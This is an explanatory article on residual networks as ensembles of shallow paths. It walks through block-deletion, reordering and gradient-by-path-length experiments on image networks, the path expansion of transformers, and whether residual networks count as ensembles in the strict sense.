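# Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths, and the path expansion of transformers

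## What is a residual connection, and what is a path through a network?

A residual network is a neural network that adds each unit's output to the unit's input, whereas in older designs the output replaces the input. The link that carries the input past the unit unchanged is the residual connection, which many papers call a skip connection or shortcut. Four researchers at Microsoft Research introduced the design for image recognition in 2015, and *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that large language models are still built on the same formula.

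At every unit, the signal can go through the unit or past it. A deep residual network can therefore be seen as many paths of different lengths, whereas an older network of the same depth is a single chain. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed this description for image networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic later used a related description to analyze language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

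### Layered networks and the trouble with depth

A neural network transforms one vector, or list of numbers, into another through a series of stages called layers. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each of a thousand categories. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function such as the rectifier (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. In a plain network of three layers, the output is f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the layers, so the third layer receives only the output of the second.

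Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and the gradient gives how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight in an early layer, the gradient contains a product with one factor for each later layer, because a change in that weight affects the output only through those layers. If each factor is about 0.5, the product over fifty layers is less than 10⁻¹⁵, so the early layers get almost no information about how to change, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. Factors above 1 make the product very large instead, which is called the exploding gradient problem.

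Textbooks usually present residual connections as a fix for vanishing gradients. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a set of lecture notes, explains that where gradients are smallest, the route with the fewest factors dominates, so links that skip layers make very small gradients less likely. The experiments that motivated the design also point to another problem. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The deeper network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, compared with 27.94% for the shallower one. It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. A solution at least as good as the 18-layer network's existed, because the 34-layer network could in principle copy that network and let the additional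 layers pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find it.

He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of this "degradation". Their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard spread, and the gradients they measured were of normal size. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) suggested another cause. They proved that in a plain rectifier network with random initial weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers to the output. Gradients in a deep plain network therefore resemble noise, even when their size is normal. In a residual network with batch normalization, the correlation falls only as about 1/√L. The proof covers networks before training, and the paper leaves open how much this "shattering"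 matters during training. Vanishing gradients are an obstacle when nothing controls the scale of the signals, but they do not by themselves explain why residual networks train so much better.

### From y = f(x) to y = x + f(x)

The change of 2015 is small on paper. A plain unit computes y = f(x). A residual unit, or block, computes

y = x + f(x)

where f is a learned function, typically two or three layers of weights. If the best thing a block can do is leave its input alone, f only has to output zero, and training can achieve that by pushing weights towards zero. A plain unit would have to learn to reproduce its input exactly through several nonlinear steps. With residual connections in place, and no additional weights, the 34-layer network of He and colleagues reached 25.03% error and the 18-layer one 27.88%, so depth now helped. They went on to 152 layers on ImageNet and 1,202 on a set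 of small images, CIFAR-10, though the last of these did worse on test images than a network of 110 layers. In the same year Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks, in which learned gates can partly close the bypass.

Applying the formula over and over gives a sum. Let x₀ be the input to the first of n blocks and xᵢ the state after block i. Then

xₙ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

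The final state is the input plus everything the blocks added. A few months later, the same group showed in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) that the gradient at any block is the gradient at the output plus a term that passes through the weights, so during training a direct signal reaches every block, however deep the network.

That factor has to be 1 or close to it. When the group multiplied every bypass by 0.5 in a network of 54 blocks, the direct signal shrank to 0.5⁵⁴ of its original size, roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the network failed to train properly. Halving the blocks' outputs as well let training converge, but the error on CIFAR-10 was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unmodified network. The 2015 design applied a rectifier after each addition, so the sum above is only approximate for that design. The 2016 version moved the rectifier inside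 the block, which made the sum exact.

### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use residual connections. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the token embedding. At each token's position, the network keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as this vector and includes everything that earlier parts of the network have added. In large models, the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

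A transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For the current token, each head computes how much to take from each position up to and including the current one, mixes information from those positions in these proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward network, is a small network that works on each position separately and adds its own result. The vector that a head or MLP adds is called its write. Programmers usually implement the heads of one layer as a single large operation, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as running each head separately and summing the writes.

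After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Applying a matrix to a sum is the same as applying it to each piece and adding the results, so we can split the logits into the direct contributions of the individual components, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

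Normalization complicates this slightly. The original transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), normalized the running sum after every addition, which rescaled everything already in it. Most modern language models normalize only the copy that goes into each block and leave the stream itself unnormalized. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) describes this as keeping an uninterrupted additive path through the depth of the network. Each block still receives a rescaled version of the stream, so the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it an approximation to treat the stream as additive without tracking normalization at each layer.

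Some recent models change the residual connection itself. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with 1.6 trillion parameters, widens the stream into several parallel copies and uses learned matrices to mix them between blocks. Xie, Wei and colleagues developed this variant at DeepSeek in *mHC* (2025). They found that unrestricted mixing could amplify the signal up to 3,000-fold in a model of 27 billion parameters, so they forced the rows and columns of each mixing matrix to sum to 1. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces plain addition with a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the token. Both designs keep routes of different lengths, but each route carries learned weights instead of the standard connection's fixed weight of 1.

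### Paths and their lengths

A path is one choice, at every block, of going through the block or past it. Its length is the number of blocks it goes through. Veit and colleagues derived paths by substituting the formula for a block into itself. For three blocks:

x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) + f₃(x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)))

Each path can be written as a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each block it goes through and a 0 for each block it goes past. The path 101 goes through the first block, past the second and through the third, so it has length 2. Three blocks allow eight paths, from 000 to 111. Each additional block doubles the number, since every existing path can continue through the new block or past it, so n blocks have 2ⁿ paths. For 54 blocks that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. In a transformer, the attention part and the MLP of each layer have their own residual connections,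 so each counts as a block. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which makes 192 blocks and about 6 × 10⁵⁷ paths. Counting its attention heads separately would give even more.

The number of paths of length k is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n, written C(n, k). For three blocks, there are 1, 3, 3 and 1 paths of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution centred on n/2, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. With 54 blocks, one path goes through all of them, 54 go through only one, and more than 95% go through between 19 and 35. Paths through a plain network, traced from neuron to neuron, all have the same length.

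### Counting is not weighing

A network simple enough to work out by hand shows what these counts leave out. Suppose each of three blocks multiplies its input by a fixed number a. A block then turns x into x + ax, which is (1 + a)x, and the whole network multiplies its input by

(1 + a)³ = 1 + 3a + 3a² + a³

Each power of a collects the paths of one length.

| Path length | Number of paths | Contribution if a = 0.1 | Contribution if a = 1 |
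|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 1.331 | 8 |

With a = 0.1, paths of length 0 and 1 supply almost 98% of the result. With a = 1, they supply half. Both networks have eight paths with the same lengths, so this difference can't be found by counting paths. Because the networks are linear, the total multiplier is also the gradient of the output with respect to the input. A plain network of three such units with a = 0.1 would have only the path of length 3, so its multiplier would be 0.001.

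In deeper networks, longer paths supply more of the output. In a network of n such blocks, the average path length, with each path weighted by its contribution, is na/(1 + a). For 54 blocks and a = 0.1, it is about 5. The path that skips every block then supplies less than 1% of the total, but most of the total still comes from paths far shorter than the 27 blocks of a typical path. For a = 1, the average is 27. When a is negative, contributions from paths of different lengths can cancel, and then no path has a meaningful share of the output. For example, with a = −0.5 and three blocks, the sum is 1 − 1.5 + 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.125, and each of the first three terms is larger in magnitude than the total.

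*On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) makes the same point about scale for real networks. Unless something limits the size of the blocks' outputs, the growing number of terms can make the network's output explode as depth increases. Scaling each block by 1/n turns the sums into averages and keeps them from exploding, though in the paper's experiments a larger factor, about 1/√n, usually gave better accuracy. He and colleagues found that in trained image networks, the layers inside blocks had smaller responses when the network was deeper. This is only weak evidence for small multipliers, because a long path's contribution depends on how strongly later blocks react to changes made by earlier ones, and a block with a small output can still react strongly. The blocks in a real network are also nonlinear, so f(a + b) is generally not f(a) + f(b), and the output does not split into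 one separate term per path as it does here.

### One pipeline or many routes

Before residual networks, the standard view of a vision system was a pipeline in which early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into shapes, and the last layers recognize whole objects. Each layer depends on the one before it, so each can perform a different step, and removing one should ruin the output of every layer after it. This view still applies to a residual network if the network works mainly through long paths, because a late block then depends on what particular earlier blocks have added.

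Suppose instead that short paths account for most of what a network computes. Many blocks could then make similar, partly redundant corrections to the same running sum, and removing one might do little harm, as Veit and colleagues reported for image networks. It would also be much less clear what it means to say that a given layer performs a given step. This matters in practice for anyone trying to reverse-engineer a language model. They could study a pipeline by going through the layers in order and asking what each one does, but with many short paths, the same function may be spread over a dozen layers, and they may need to explain a particular path, or a sum of several, rather than any single layer.

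## What did removing and reordering blocks of image networks show?

To test how much a residual network depends on individual blocks, Veit and colleagues removed or reordered blocks in trained networks, then measured how many images the networks misclassified without retraining. Their main network had 110 layers and sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. It had 54 blocks of two layers each, plus a layer at the start and a classifier at the end. They ran similar tests on a 200-layer network with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they also trained a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections. They gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any one of them.

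The 54 blocks fall into three stages of 18. Within a stage, every block receives and returns an array of the same shape, except for a downsampling block at the start of the second and third stages. Each downsampling block halves the height and width of the array and doubles the number of channels (the separate feature maps stacked in it), from 16 to 32 and then to 64. The bypass around such a block can't just copy its input, because the input and output shapes differ. Veit and colleagues trained the networks in the standard way, without dropping any blocks, so the networks had no training with blocks missing or reordered.

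### Deleting one block

Veit and colleagues deleted a block by replacing y = x + f(x) with y = x, which drops the learned function f but keeps the residual connection. This removes every path through f, which is half of them, and leaves 2⁵³ of the original 2⁵⁴. A VGG network has only one path, so deleting a layer breaks that path.

Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, an error of about 90% with ten categories. Deleting a single block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except that deleting a downsampling block raised the error modestly. The results were similar for the ImageNet network, though deleting its downsampling blocks had a larger effect.

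The contrast with VGG is partly due to the two designs. After a deletion in VGG, the next layer receives numbers unlike any it received during training. In a residual network, the next block still gets something close to its usual input, as long as the missing addition was small. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, used this to explain the same results without an ensemble. In their view, the blocks of a stage make successive small corrections to one shared estimate, a process called iterative refinement. Removing one correction makes the estimate a little worse, but later blocks can still use it. The results of deleting single blocks fit both the ensemble account and the iterative refinement account.

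Deleting a block does a lot of harm if the block makes a large change. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test on four residual networks, again with CIFAR-10. Two of them, a 110-layer network and a wide one, had learned layers between the stages to change the shape of the data, and no single deletion had a drastic effect. The other two networks had no such layers. Their first few blocks changed the data far more than later ones did, with additions up to twice as large as the input, and deleting one of these blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic. Most of the later blocks could be deleted individually with almost no effect. It seems that some part of the network has to carry out a few large transformations in sequence, and the early blocks do this if no other layer does.

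Tolerance also depends on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset one block at a time to its random initial weights and averaged the resulting error over all blocks except the first in each stage. For a 152-layer network on CIFAR-10, the error rose from 8.54% to 8.74%. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, it rose from 34.74% to 38.54%, with large differences between blocks. In an 18-layer network, many ordinary blocks were sensitive to resetting. Resetting differs slightly from deleting, since the block still adds something, but the results suggest that the 54-block network on CIFAR-10 was a favourable case because it had many blocks for a fairly easy task.

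### Deleting several blocks

Veit and colleagues then deleted random sets of blocks. The error increased smoothly with the number deleted, and after ten deletions the network misclassified around one image in five. They took the smooth increase as a sign of ensemble-like behaviour, because an ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses members. A smooth increase alone doesn't make the network an ensemble in the strict sense.

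Veit and colleagues describe the drop in performance up to ten deletions as slight, but the intact network misclassified only about 6% of images, so its error had more than tripled by then. They report a severe drop after twenty deletions. They also put the 2⁴⁴ paths left after ten deletions at roughly a millionth of the original 2⁵⁴, but the correct fraction is about a thousandth.

An average over random deletions can also hide a lot of variation. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, tested 500 different selections of blocks to skip in a 110-layer network, using the same images each time. With 37 of the 54 blocks skipped, the best and worst selections differed by 49.61 percentage points in accuracy. Every selection of 37 blocks leaves exactly 2¹⁷ paths, so accuracy does not depend only on the number of paths left.

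Blocks that are dispensable one at a time may not be dispensable together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually unimportant layers of their 152-layer network at once, it performed poorly. With a different grouping, they could reset about half of the layers together with a much smaller loss in performance. Some blocks can evidently substitute for each other, so the network needs at least one of them.

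Newer image networks vary widely in how many deletions they tolerate:

- *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) covers vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image. Accuracy declined gradually as more layers went, always with the first block kept, and larger models coped better. Models pre-trained on large datasets coped worse, perhaps because they made fuller use of their layers.
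- *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports that the accuracy of one vision transformer, ViT-B, was close to zero once a third of its blocks were gone. The same comparison leaves out ResNet, the standard residual network for images, as "much more fragile than ViT-B".

The second result shows that the 2016 finding is far from being a general property of residual connections. The 54-block network still classified most images correctly after losing ten blocks, less than a fifth of its total, but other residual networks have failed after losing a third.

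### Swapping blocks

In a third test, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks. This removes paths, as deletion does, but also creates paths that did not exist during training. A block that used to receive the outputs of ten earlier blocks might now receive the outputs of three. They measured the reordering with the Kendall tau coefficient, which compares the order of every pair of blocks before and after. It is 1 if nothing has moved and −1 if the order is reversed. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled, and mild reordering increased it only a little.

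They could swap only blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same shape, and they left the downsampling blocks in place. Greff and colleagues point out that this keeps every block within its own stage. A block from the last stage therefore never ran before one from the first. The original paper says that the swaps put high-level transformations before low-level ones, but this can be true only within a stage. Even if the order within each stage were completely random, the new order of the whole network would have an average rank correlation (Kendall tau) of about 0.7 with the original, because blocks in different stages keep their relative positions. The test shows that the order within a stage is fairly flexible. It can't show whether the order of the stages matters, and the most important dependencies should be between stages if the pipeline view is right.

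A standard vision transformer has the same width throughout, so any layer can go in any position. *LayerShuffle* (2024) took several such models and, at test time, shuffled their layers and removed some of them. Every model failed except the one whose layers had run in random order during training. Training can make a network tolerate reordering, but residual connections alone do not guarantee it.

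### Measuring the gradient by path length

The deletions and swaps concern a network's predictions. Veit and colleagues also wanted to know which paths carry the gradient during training. They worked with the trained 54-block network and proceeded as follows:

1. Run a batch of training images forward through the whole network.
2. Choose k of the 54 blocks at random. This fixes one path of length k.
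3. Send the gradient backwards from the output. At the k chosen blocks, let it go only through the learned function, and at the other blocks only through the bypass.
4. Record the norm (the length of the vector) of the gradient that arrives at the input.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times for each k, and multiply the typical norm by the number of paths of that length, C(54, k).

The norm of a single path's gradient fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path, while the number of paths of a given length rises steeply up to 27 blocks. Multiplying the two gives the total gradient from paths of each length, which peaks at an intermediate length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers. Veit and colleagues called these the effective paths. They make up only 0.45% of all paths in the network.

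The simple network from the previous section, in which each block multiplies its input by a fixed number a, reproduces this result surprisingly well. Its average path length, weighted by contribution, was n·a/(1 + a). The middle of the range from 5 to 17 is 11. Setting the average to 11 for 54 blocks gives

54a/(1 + a) = 11, so a = 11/43 ≈ 0.26

On this estimate, a block passes on about a quarter of the gradient through its learned function and all of it through the bypass. There are about 20,000 times as many 27-block paths as 11-block paths, but each carries about three billion times less gradient, so the 27-block paths together contribute very little. With a = 0.26, paths of 5 to 17 blocks supply about 97% of the total gradient, which agrees with the measurement. The estimate uses an average, and real blocks differ from one another.

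Batch normalization is one likely reason that a is so small. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, analyzed residual networks at the start of training. Each block adds an output of about the same size to the running sum, so the sum's variance after ℓ blocks is about ℓ. Before block ℓ uses the sum, normalization divides it by about √ℓ to bring it back to a standard size, which shrinks the gradient returning through the block by the same factor. So a is about 1/√ℓ, which is 1 for the first block, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.14 for the fiftieth. Adding up a/(1 + a) over 54 such blocks gives an average path length of about 10, close to the midpoint of the measured range. The analysis assumes one weight layer per block and random weights, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that short paths dominate the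 gradient even before training.

The measurement has several limitations. Multiplying norms by counts treats all gradients as if they pointed in the same direction, but gradients from different paths can cancel. If the directions were unrelated, the squared norms would add up instead of the norms, and the average path length would be 54a²/(1 + a²), or only about 3 blocks for the same a. Systematic cancellation among short paths could shift the average toward longer ones. Veit and colleagues also measured the gradient in a trained network, although their claim is about training as a whole. And the forward pass used all 54 blocks, so even the gradient of a one-block path depends on a state that every earlier block helped to produce. The experiment shows how the training signal gets back to the input, but not that the network could compute its answer using short paths alone.

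Later measurements show that the preference for short paths varies between networks. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, repeated the experiment and found the same steep decay in ResNets with 110, 101 and 152 layers. They concluded that blocks beyond about 17 were largely wasted, and designed shallower, wider networks, the best of which had 17 blocks. In one of these, Model A, long and short paths carried gradients of more similar size. Their designs outperformed much deeper networks on ImageNet, so at least on that task, great depth was not necessary for good accuracy.

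In *The Effective Depth Paradox*, Fischer and Pitts (2026) measured a gradient-weighted average path length in ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and in GoogLeNet, which runs several branches in parallel. This weighted average was only 12–17% below the plain average over all paths, whereas the gap for the 110-layer network is about 59%, from 27 blocks down to 11. In the simple formula, the smaller ResNets have an a of roughly 0.7. Fischer and Pitts trained only on CIFAR-10, and they warn that the small gap may not hold for much deeper networks. The earlier results suggest it doesn't, and a strong bias towards short paths seems specific to very deep, fairly narrow networks.

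### Which paths survive a deletion?

Veit and colleagues used the gradient result to explain the deletions. A path survives only if none of its blocks are among those deleted, so long paths are much more vulnerable than short ones. If d of n blocks go, a path of length x has to fit into the remaining n − d blocks, and the fraction of such paths that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

For the 54-block network, the formula gives:

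| Blocks deleted | Paths of 5 blocks | Paths of 11 blocks | Paths of 17 blocks | Paths of 27 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 80% | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.3% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |

The paper argues that the network still works after ten deletions because many of the effective paths remain. By the formula, a large share remains only among the shortest of these paths. About a third of the 5-block paths remain, but just 1.5% of the 17-block paths. If we also weight each path by its gradient, using a = 0.26 as before, the total over all paths falls from (1 + a)⁵⁴ to (1 + a)⁴⁴, about a tenth of its original value. After twenty deletions it is about a hundredth.

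A network with a tenth of its path weight still classified four out of five images correctly. This could mean that the remaining paths duplicate much of what the removed ones did, as Veit and colleagues believe. It could also mean that a path's share of the gradient is a poor measure of its share in the prediction. We can't tell from their experiments which explanation is right, because the researchers never measured what individual paths contribute to the output.

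### Training with blocks missing

Training a network without long paths is a more direct test of whether they are needed. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a similar method, which switches off a random set of blocks for each mini-batch, the small group of images used for one training step. The chance that a block stays active falls linearly from nearly 1 for the first block to 0.5 for the last, on the reasoning that later blocks rely on the simple features that early ones extract. In a network of 54 blocks, about 40 are active on average. At test time all blocks are active, but the network multiplies each block's output by the probability that it was active during training, so that the sum stays about the same size as in training.

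The method cut training time by about a quarter and reduced the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%. A 1,202-layer network had an error of 4.91% with the method and 6.67% without it. Huang and colleagues attributed the improvement to larger gradients in the first layers, since the gradients had fewer blocks to pass through, and to the procedure's similarity to training an ensemble of networks with different depths and shared weights. On ImageNet, however, a 152-layer network had a slightly higher error with stochastic depth (21.98%) than without it (21.78%) after equally long training.

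Veit and colleagues adapted this idea to test their effective paths. They trained a 54-block network from scratch, with exactly 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. Path lengths in a network of 23 blocks centre on 11.5, close to the middle of the effective range. The 54-block network reached an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained with all blocks active, and the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that training does not need the long paths.

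This is probably their strongest result, because it changes the training itself without reducing accuracy. But the subnetworks match the effective paths only loosely. A 23-block subnetwork still contains paths up to 23 blocks long, although only about 0.5% of its paths are longer than 17. The average length of 11.5 counts all paths equally, while the range from 5 to 17 in the full network came from weighting paths by gradient. If each block still passed on about a quarter of the gradient, most of the gradient in a 23-block subnetwork would come from paths only about 5 blocks long. The experiment may therefore have trained on even shorter paths than intended, which would strengthen the conclusion.

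A bigger problem is that dropping blocks during training can itself improve accuracy, as Huang and colleagues found with the same type of network and the same images. Some of that benefit could have offset a loss from removing the long paths. The retraining shows that a network can reach about 6% error on CIFAR-10 without paths of more than 23 blocks in any training step. It doesn't show whether long paths help when they are available, or whether a harder task would need them. The new network also still had 54 different blocks to train, though it used at most 23 at a time, so the result doesn't mean that a network with only 23 blocks would do as well.

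Training with missing blocks should also make a network less sensitive to losing them later. Veit and colleagues repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth and saw only a slight improvement, mainly at the downsampling blocks. They took this as further evidence that the blocks of an ordinary residual network already depend little on each other. But single deletions harmed the ordinary network so little that there was hardly any room for improvement. Korol and colleagues compared the two kinds of training with many blocks missing, and found that the network trained with stochastic depth was much more robust on average. When they also skipped its least important blocks first and always kept the first block of each stage, accuracy fell by only 0.23 percentage points with 20 blocks removed. With 36 removed, the network still classified 81.51% of the images correctly.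 The blocks of an ordinary residual network evidently depend on each other a good deal, but this becomes visible only when several are missing at once.

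## Is a residual network an ensemble in the strict sense?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictors into one prediction. For example, five networks trained separately on the same photographs might each give a probability for every category. The average of their outputs is usually more accurate than any one network's, because the networks make partly different mistakes. Veit and colleagues stated in 2016 that residual networks are not strict ensembles and only behave similarly. How similar they are depends on which requirements of an ensemble their paths meet.

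### What an ensemble requires

A precise definition comes from Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. Each member maps the input to a prediction of the target, and the ensemble takes a weighted average, normally with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. The diversity of the ensemble is the average loss of its members minus the loss of the ensemble. For squared error, this equals the spread of the members around their average:

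Σ wⱼ(fⱼ − f̄)² = Σ wⱼ(fⱼ − y)² − (f̄ − y)²

Here fⱼ is the prediction of member j, wⱼ its weight, f̄ the average and y the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two equally weighted members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, or 6.5 on average, but the average prediction of 10.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The diversity is 6.25. If both members had predicted 13, the diversity would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error.

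Averaging therefore helps only if the members' errors are at least partly independent. If the errors of M members each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). Ten members reduce the variance to σ²/10 if ρ = 0, but if ρ = 0.5, even 10¹⁶ members leave it above σ²/2.

Researchers disagree about whether the members also have to be trained separately. Jeffares and colleagues count any method that aggregates several predictions of the target as an ensemble. In *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016) introduced ResNeXt, a network that adds up the outputs of many parallel branches in each block. They considered it imprecise to call this ensembling, because the branches are trained jointly.

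### Can a path predict anything alone?

In a nonlinear network, a single path has no output of its own. On the path 101, the third block receives the first block's output only as part of a sum that also includes the input and the second block's output. A subnetwork, which is the network with some blocks deleted, does produce its own prediction, so it is a better candidate for an ensemble member. A network of n blocks has 2ⁿ subnetworks, as many as it has paths.

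In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran every subnetwork of two standard image networks trained on ImageNet, then averaged each network's outputs. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and therefore 256 subnetworks, while ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and 65,536 subnetworks. The average agreed with the full network's top category on only 0.6% of images for ResNet-18 and 2.5% for ResNet-34. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would agree on 0.1%.

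This rules out the literal claim that a residual network averages the predictions of all its subnetworks, at least for these two networks. The test is harsh, though, because each block is missing from half of the subnetworks, and only one in eight subnetworks keeps all three downsampling blocks. Both networks are also much shallower than the 54-block network behind the original claim, and that network has far too many subnetworks to run them all.

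Yan and colleagues also measured how much the effect of one block depends on the others. For two blocks, they took the output with both present, subtracted the output with each one alone, and added back the output with neither. The result is zero if the two blocks contribute independently. For larger sets, the same method removes the effects of all smaller sets. The result for each set is called a term, and its order is the number of blocks in the set. In ResNet-18, terms of orders 4 to 6 made up 72% of the total squared size for the predicted category's score, while terms up to order 3 made up 14%. The average order was 5.0 out of a maximum of 8, and in ResNet-34 it was 9.9 out of 16.

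These high orders may partly reflect irregular variation in the outputs. A term for k blocks adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so such variation makes the terms for larger sets bigger. If the output changed completely at random with each choice of blocks, the average order would be two-thirds of the number of blocks, or 5.3 and 10.7, close to the measured values. The measurements clearly show that the blocks' effects do not simply add up, but they are much weaker evidence that particular groups of five or ten blocks work together.

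Blocks would contribute more independently if each added only a little. Dherin and Munn presented a series expansion as a proof of the ensemble view. Its first-order part is a sum of n one-block models that all read the same encoded input, and this part outweighs the higher-order corrections if every block's addition is small enough. They acknowledge that the analogy is not exact, because the paths share parameters. Yan and colleagues shrank the blocks' additions in the trained networks and found that the interactions moved to lower orders, but the predictions also changed. When they scaled ResNet-18's additions to 80% of their normal size, 73% of its top predictions stayed the same, and at half size only 5% did. The one-block models therefore do not dominate in these networks at their normal scale.

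Another difference is that a residual network sums its blocks' outputs instead of averaging them. Scaling each output by 1/n would make the sum an average, but the outputs still would not be predictions. A block that raises the score for "cat" by 2 corrects the score that the rest of the network provides, and the correction means little without that score.

### Shared weights and joint training

All the paths of the 54-block network share the same 54 sets of block weights. Two paths chosen at random typically have 13 or 14 blocks in common, about half the blocks in each, so their errors can hardly be independent. Deleting ten blocks more than tripled the network's error, even though trillions of paths remained. If the paths were independent predictors, averaging the remaining ones would work practically as well as averaging the original quadrillions. The deletion results better fit a few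 dozen partly redundant contributions.

Shared weights alone do not rule out an ensemble. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produces subnetworks that share weights, and Veit and colleagues describe it as equivalent to averaging over exponentially many networks. Dropout trains each sampled subnetwork to do the task, and stochastic depth does the same with random sets of blocks. Ordinary training of a residual network, however, only requires the complete sum to be right.

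Jeffares and colleagues studied what this kind of training does to a genuine ensemble. They trained sets of networks on ImageNet, either separately or jointly on the loss of their averaged prediction. Separate training gave higher accuracy for all eight types and sizes of network tested, by about 4 to 14 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy with separate training and 62.74% with joint training. The reason was what the paper calls learner collusion, in which some members shift their predictions up and others down so that the shifts cancel in the average. This looks like diversity but doesn't help on new data. In regression tests, removing a few members at random seriously harmed jointly trained ensembles but barely affected separately trained ones.

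A residual network is also trained on its combined output, so it could easily have developed the same dependence. Joint training does not guarantee that deleting one block will have only a small effect, which makes that result more informative than it first seems. For the same reason, an ensemble in the broad sense need not tolerate deletion.

### Replacing depth with parallel functions

The best experimental support for the ensemble view comes from Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*. They reasoned that if a deep residual network works like a collection of shallow ones, a shallow network with many functions side by side should do about as well. Their block computes

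y = x + f¹(x) + f²(x) + … + fᵏ(x)

where all k functions read the same input. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. Two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters, 1.7 million, had published errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. The 14-layer network has only six blocks, so no signal goes through more than six functions in sequence, compared with 54 in the deeper networks. Long chains of dependent steps are evidently not necessary for this level of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

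Some depth is still necessary. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block and the same number of parameters had an error of 7.37%. Abdi and Nahavandi also trained matched pairs of networks five times each, with these median errors:

| Parameters | Four functions per block | One function per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 8 layers: 9.28% | 24 layers: 7.75% |
| 1.0 million | 20 layers: 6.31% | 68 layers: 6.27% |
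| 1.7 million | 30 layers: 5.89% | 110 layers: 6.02% |

Greater depth is clearly better for the smallest networks, while parallel functions are slightly better for the largest. The 110-layer network also had a lower error here than in its published results, so the 14-layer network's 6.42% is close to it but does not equal it. The pattern was the same on ImageNet. An 18-layer network with two functions per block had a higher error than an ordinary 34-layer network (27.39% against 26.73%), while a 101-layer one had a slightly lower error than an ordinary 200-layer network (21.53% against 21.66%).

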